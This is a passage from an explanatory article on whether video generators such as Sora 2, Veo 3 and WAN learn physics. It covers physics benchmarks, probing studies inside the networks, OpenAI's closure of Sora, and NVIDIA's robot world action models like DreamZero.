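The two scores for Sora 2 come from the same prompts, six months apart. The first is from a single run and the second is an average of four. The score probably dropped because OpenAI changed the model or some setting and the camera began to move more, not because Sora 2 lost most of its ability to simulate physics. When Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts to describe a fixed camera and a scientific demonstration, the April score doubled to 25.3, largely because unwanted camera movement fell. A large part of the score can evidently depend on whether a model keeps the camera still.

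Rädsch and colleagues also found that about a third of the original prompts were unclear and that 30 per cent of the films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these faults and the test's averaging method changed the ranking of the six models considerably.

Some of the rise comes from selection. NVIDIA raised its score from 59.7 to 63.4 by generating several continuations and keeping the one that a separate scoring system rated best. This improves the videos, but the higher score is weaker evidence of what the generator has learned. Developers have also made Physics-IQ a target, with a public competition in 2025. And because companies seldom publish how much data and computing power they used, outsiders can't tell how much of the progress is due to scale, which is what Marcus and the Sora team disagreed about.

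A newer kind of test measures whether a video obeys a particular physical law. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 such tasks, from pendulums to melting ice. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and rises v²/4g. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance at any speed, and a program can check this in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene. The test therefore doesn't rely on people or AI systems to judge whether a clip looks plausible, as older tests such as VideoPhy (2024) do. AI judges are unreliable on physics. Gao and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88 per cent of questions about the objects in videos, but only 65 per cent of those about physics.

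Eight models produced 1,280 videos for this test, and the best scored 57.76 out of 100. Fifteen of the 100 points are for keeping objects consistent from frame to frame, so the best model must have earned at least half of the points for physics. That is well short of a physics engine, but it suggests that the model has learned something about how things move. The eight included Cosmos 3 Super and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, but no version of Sora or Google's Veo.

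Picture quality is still a poor guide to motion. *RigidBench* (2026) tested video models on 100 examples of moving solid objects. Compared with each rival from another company, Seedance 2.0 Fast followed the correct path in three dimensions more closely on at least 65 per cent of the examples, but its frames were less similar to the reference video on at least 91 per cent. A model like that could score poorly on Physics-IQ, which compares pixels, because of how its frames look rather than how its objects move.

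*WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests whether video models can predict what will happen next in a scene. Its 436 cases cover more than physics, and logical puzzles are among the hardest. Models available only as a service did about twice as well as models that anyone can download. The downloadable models were worse mainly at showing what happens during motion, and the gap was smaller for still frames.

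Google DeepMind's study of Veo 3 makes the strongest case that large video models pick up general abilities. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 visual tasks it had not been specifically trained for and compared it with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. They take Veo 3's successes as a sign that video models may become general-purpose tools for vision, much as language models did for text. However, a language model rewrites each prompt before Veo receives it, and the researchers accept that some of the solutions probably came from the language model.

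Sora also used a GPT model to rewrite prompts, so the same doubt applies to Fan's clip. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall either because the network has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the text said that it falls. In *Thinking in Video*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models which generate speech as well as pictures stated the correct cause and effect more reliably than they showed it in the video. This suggests that a model can encode what should happen and still fail to show it.

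### Inside the networks

Videos alone can't settle whether a network simulates in Millière's weak sense. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked inside WAN, CogVideoX and LTX, three downloadable video generators, each with one to two billion parameters. The test videos came in pairs, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object ceasing to exist while out of sight.

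A generator normally makes its own video, so to study its response to an existing one, the researchers ran the process in reverse. They started from the test video, followed the network's own steps back to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained probes on those activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

The probes were right about 81 per cent of the time for WAN, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes on the compressed video, before it entered the transformer, did no better than guessing. If the impossible videos had differed in some trivial way, such as brightness, these probes would probably have detected it too. So the transformer seems to compute something about plausibility that the probes could not extract from its input.

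Esmati and colleagues also ran Kang's videos of falling balls through the three generators. Probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed nearly as well. But the videos showed the whole flight, so the network needed only to preserve the speed, not to work out what would follow from it.

None of this shows that a generator uses the information. One way to test whether it does, described in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), is to remove a property and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

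Esmati and colleagues partly carried out such a test. They added noise to one layer at a time while the network generated a video, and measured how much less plausible the result became. Noise in the early layers often reduced plausibility the most, although the probes had worked best in the middle and later layers. The researchers think that the physical structure forms early but only becomes easy for probes to detect in later layers. But noise in an early layer disrupts everything that depends on that layer, including features unrelated to physics. They also measured the loss of plausibility with the same kind of probe, and they describe their causal evidence as partial. The experiment on Stable Diffusion was more specific, because it targeted only an object's position.

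In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found that they could use hidden information in CogVideoX to judge a video's physical plausibility while it was still largely noise. They then steered generation towards the more promising attempts, which made the videos more plausible without any retraining. The improvement suggests that CogVideoX wasn't making full use of the information, since otherwise steering would have helped little.

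LeCun's objection, that predicting pixels is the wrong way to learn about the world, has had a test of its own. He is one of the co-authors of the study by Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The method resembles the one that psychologists use with infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. For V-JEPA, surprise is the distance between its prediction and the outcome:

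surprise = ‖ predicted description − actual description ‖

If V-JEPA has learned some intuitive physics, its prediction error should be larger for impossible events than for possible ones. It generally was, with no training on the task, though V-JEPA's accuracy varied across conditions. Models that predict pixels performed closer to chance.

This supports LeCun against Fan, but it also counts against Marcus, who took Sora's faults as evidence against the idea that physics can be learned from sense data alone. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics from ordinary video by a general method, without built-in knowledge of objects.

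Esmati and colleagues' results suggest the opposite about pixels. In their experiment all three generators beat V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, with WAN scoring 81 per cent against 71 for one version of V-JEPA 2. But the two studies measure different things. The V-JEPA study measures surprise, which is calculated directly from the model's own predictions, while Esmati and colleagues train a probe on labelled examples of possible and impossible events. Generators may contain at least as much information about plausibility as V-JEPA does, but in a form that requires something like a trained probe to extract.

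Sora shared the general design of these generators and was probably much larger, so it may well have held similar information. That would support Fan's claim only in a limited sense, because a physics engine also has to compute where a ball goes next, and Kang's networks got this wrong when the ball was slower than any in their training data.

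## Whether video models can predict the results of actions

Nobody could steer the first Sora while it generated a clip. OpenAI and Fan have both since turned towards robots, where a wrong prediction is easy to notice. For example, a model might predict that a gripper will lift a cup, but the cup stays on the table when the gripper closes.

### Sora 2 and the missed shot

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. In the announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, the Sora team called earlier video models "overoptimistic" because they distorted reality to deliver what the prompt asked for. If a basketball player missed a shot, the team said, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it would rebound off the backboard. The team argued that a useful simulator must be able to show failure as well as success.

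That is a sensible standard, since a robot that can predict only successful grasps can't tell a good grip from a bad one. But a rebound only partly answers LeCun's objection that a generator needs to produce just one plausible video. A missed basketball shot is plausible too, and a model trained on enough games can produce a video of one. To show that it can predict misses, the model would have to correctly predict the outcomes of many throws from the ball's speed and angle at release. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for such a test.

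OpenAI also wrote that Sora 2's mistakes often appear to be those of the "internal agent" it is implicitly modelling. On this view, a clip in which a gymnast falls over correctly simulates a gymnast's mistake. That may be true of some clips, but it makes the model's errors hard to count, because the same fall can be counted as a success or a failure.

Users had some control over Sora's videos. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, they could supply the opening frame, edit a finished clip, or extend it up to six times with a new prompt each time, to a maximum of two minutes. A prompt such as "she turns around" is a kind of action, but users could give one only between segments, and a single render might take several minutes. A driver deciding whether to brake now or a second later needs predictions that are much more fine-grained and arrive sooner.

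### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The developer interface and the Sora 2 models followed on 24 September. A spokesperson said the research team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

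Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was ending Sora because it needed to concentrate its computing and product capacity on other work, including automated researchers (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*). Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

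None of this is evidence about Sora's physics. A simulator's profit depends on what it costs to run and what users will pay, and users may enjoy clips with poor physics. OpenAI's decision to keep the research team shows that it still thought the approach worth pursuing, but not that the approach works.

Peebles has since left OpenAI and co-founded a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up adapt and sell Sora, but they had not agreed on whether the start-up would receive the model's parameters, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information.

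### Fan's second version of the claim

Fan, who now leads NVIDIA's robotics research, set out his current view on 20 April 2026 at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises the talk. Fan made much the same claim about Google's Veo 3 as he had about Sora. He said the model had learned gravity, buoyancy and reflection without anyone coding them in: "Physics emerge by predicting the next blob of pixels at scale."

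This time he conceded that Veo 3 sometimes cheats because it "figures out that if you're not looking, geometry is optional", and he called the result "physics slop". Marcus had made a similar complaint about the Sora clip in which one man vanished behind another.

Fan expects robotics to repeat the history of language models. A network would first learn to predict the next physical state of the world, then learn to connect its predictions to a robot's movements, and finally improve through trial and error. He calls this "the great parallel". charlottexia objects in *Would "The Great Parallel" for Embodied AI Come True?* that researchers still disagree about which architecture to use, how to collect data and how to represent the state of the world.

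Fan criticises the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which has dominated robotics for about three years. Engineers build one by taking a network trained on pictures and text and adding a part that outputs motor commands. A robot running a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because the network recognises her and learned to move cans from robot data. It will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data didn't include that skill. Fan thinks this is because these models are good at "nouns" and poor at "physics and verbs". He proposes starting from a video generator instead, and he helped lead two NVIDIA projects that tried it.

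### Training a robot on generated video

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used a video model to produce practice material. Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune a video generator on recordings of a robot that a person is operating by remote control, so that it learns how this robot's body moves.
2. They give the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "pour water", and it produces videos of the robot doing the task.
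3. The videos contain no motor commands, so a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, looks at pairs of frames and estimates which commands would take the robot from one to the other.
4. They train the robot's controller on the videos and the estimated commands.

The most revealing experiment used recordings of a humanoid robot, the GR1, only picking things up and putting them down. The researchers generated 50 videos of each of 14 other behaviours and trained the robot's controller with them, without any human demonstrations of those behaviours. The robot scored 43.2 per cent on average, compared with 11.2 per cent when the same controller was trained only on the pick-and-place recordings. Scores with the generated videos ranged from 10 per cent for closing a lunchbox to 95 per cent for watering flowers. In rooms that had not appeared in the recordings, the average was 28.5 per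 cent, while the controller trained without generated videos scored at or near zero.

Some of these points are for partial success. In the pouring task, for example, the robot got half marks for picking up the bottle. But the recordings contained no pouring or ironing, so the generator must have supplied some information about how these tasks look when a robot does them.

Jang and colleagues also compared eight video models and found that the ones that followed instructions and physics better tended to produce better robot controllers. Physical accuracy in a video therefore has a practical use that picture quality alone doesn't have.

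### How a world action model works

DreamGen's video model runs only before the robot moves. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, which keeps predicting while the robot works. The paper calls it a world action model, a robot controller that predicts future video and the robot's actions together. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and started as a larger version of WAN, one of the generators in which Esmati and colleagues found information about physical plausibility.

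Suppose the instruction is to untie a shoelace. DreamZero receives the instruction, the last few seconds of camera footage and the present positions of the robot's joints. It then starts from noise, as Sora did, but the noise stands for two things: the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 sets of motor commands that the robot will need in that time, at 30 a second. The network removes the noise from both together. In symbols, leaving out the joint positions, it learns

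p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor on the right is the probability of a particular future, given what the camera has seen and what the user wants. Sora did something close to this when it continued a clip. The second is the probability of the motor commands, given that future. A single network predicts both at once, in this case how the fingers will pull the lace and which commands would make them do it.

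The robot carries out the commands while its camera records what happens. DreamZero then replaces the frames it predicted with the real ones and predicts again. If the fingers missed the lace, the next prediction starts from frames that show the miss. The first Sora had no such correction, so a mistake early in a clip could affect everything after it.

Training is much like Sora's, except that the researchers add noise to recorded commands as well as to video. The robot recordings add about 500 hours of examples that pair each movement on screen with the command that caused it. Ordinary web video doesn't include such commands.

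Speed was a serious obstacle because a simple version took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. The researchers cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by training a version that can choose its actions while its predicted video is still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, that version made 74 per cent progress, compared with 83 for the slower one. This is evidence that the robot doesn't need a finished video to act on, and it partly answers LeCun's complaint about generating every leaf.

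### What the robots could do

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. For the tests on the two-armed AgiBot G1, the researchers trained them further on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. Those tests used unfamiliar surroundings and objects. "Progress" gives credit for completing part of a task.

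| Test | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 tasks of a kind seen in training | progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks | progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka single arm, 20 new tasks | progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka single arm, 20 new tasks | full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The new tasks for the AgiBot included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero's highest score was 85.7 per cent, for taking a hat off a mannequin. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them partial credit.

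In the last row, 22.5 per cent means nine successes in 40 attempts, two at each of the 20 tasks. The best VLA had five successes, and a gap of four could easily be luck. The AgiBot gaps are larger and come from 80 attempts per model, so they are better evidence that starting from video helps with unfamiliar movements. They do not show whether predicting video is the reason, because the two kinds of model also differ in their original training data. When the researchers gave all the models many hours of demonstrations of one task, DreamZero was clearly ahead only at packing fruit, and about level at folding shirts and clearing tables.

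Another experiment bears more directly on whether a model can learn what to do by watching alone. The researchers showed DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, without motor commands. Its progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Twenty minutes of video of a different robot raised it to 55.4 per cent. If the errors are independent, the standard error on the first gain is about 13 points, nearly as large as the 16-point gain, so the result is promising but uncertain.

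A larger model and more varied recordings both helped, as Peebles's argument would predict. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the version with five billion parameters made 21 per cent progress, and the version with 14 billion made 50 per cent. The smaller version was more prone to predicting things that weren't there and then acting on them. When the researchers replaced the varied recordings with the same number of hours of repetitive ones, the larger version's progress fell to 33 per cent.

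Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video. The robot usually did what the video showed, even when the video was wrong. As Fan put it in his talk, "If the video hallucinates, the action fails." Improving the video model should therefore improve the robot's actions, but the network still makes mistakes about the world.

DreamZero keeps at most 6.6 seconds of video in memory, and the researchers did not test it on tasks that require memory. It could therefore lose track of an object that has been out of sight for ten seconds, as Sora did with the man in the tan shirt. It also has difficulty with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock. It needs two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips to make about seven predictions a second, whereas VLAs can make more than 20 on consumer hardware.

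### Asking what would happen instead

DreamZero produces actions, but it does not take a proposed action and predict the result, as a world model in the strict sense must. A user who wants to predict what would happen if the robot pulled the other end of the lace can only change the instruction and see what DreamZero generates.

LeCun's approach works the other way round. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models that predict abstract descriptions instead of pixels. The main example on robots, V-JEPA 2, dates from his time at Meta. It learned from video first and then from 62 hours of robot data. To choose a movement, it considers many possible actions a and picks the one that minimises

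‖ predicted description after a − description of the goal ‖

where the goal is a photograph of the desired result. This is planning by comparison, and the system can only do it because it predicts a different outcome for each action.

Meta reported in 2025 that a robot arm using this method succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, and 65 per cent with a box, in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The method needed photographs of the intermediate stages as well as of the goal, and choosing each action took about 16 seconds. When Meta's researchers planned in the same way with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, each action took about four minutes and the arm never managed to pick up and place an object. LeCun was right that generating pixels is wasteful under those conditions, because the system has to generate a video for every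 action it considers.

Ye and colleagues avoid search by generating one future and its actions together. They argue that their method suits real-time control better, and the speed figures support this, though DreamZero ran on much more powerful hardware. The success rates of DreamZero and V-JEPA 2 can't be compared fairly because no common test covers both. DreamZero follows spoken-style instructions for tasks such as ironing, while V-JEPA 2 matched photographs in a few simple tasks on a different robot.

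### Worlds that respond, and the forecast about graphics

NVIDIA also has a video model, DreamDojo, that accepts actions as input. In his talk, Fan described it as a simulator in which robots can practise. He said it receives a continuous stream of motor signals and returns pictures and sensor readings in real time, with "no graphics engine involved". DreamDojo fits the strict definition of a world model much better than Sora did. It also has to be accurate in places where a film does not, because a robot that learns by trial and error will exploit any mistake that makes its task easier. If cups in the simulator stick to any hand that touches them, the robot will learn to touch cups instead of gripping them.

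Google DeepMind built the best-known version for people, Genie 3, which it announced in August 2025. Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt and lets the user move through it at 24 frames a second. Each new frame depends on the user's latest action. Google DeepMind said that the model could retain details from about a minute earlier, so a user who turns away from a painted wall and back again should see the same paint. It also said that users could take few kinds of action, that several independent characters were hard to simulate together, and that a world stayed consistent for only a few minutes. When Google opened the system to some paying subscribers in January 2026, it capped each session at 60 seconds.

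These systems are the closest yet to the "data-driven UE" of Fan's first post, the learned engine that he expected to replace every hand-engineered graphics pipeline. Fan set no date, so the forecast hasn't failed, but it is far from coming true. If a player unlocks a door, a game has to show it open three hours later, including to everyone else who is playing. A conventional engine does this by changing one entry in its list of objects. A model that stores its world in recent video frames loses the information that the door is open when those frames drop out of its memory.

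Fan's plans for robotics still include conventional graphics. Sugi describes two halves of his simulation programme: DreamDojo, and a system in which a user photographs a room with a phone, software turns the picture into separate three-dimensional objects, and a simulator produces endless variations of the scene for robots to practise in.
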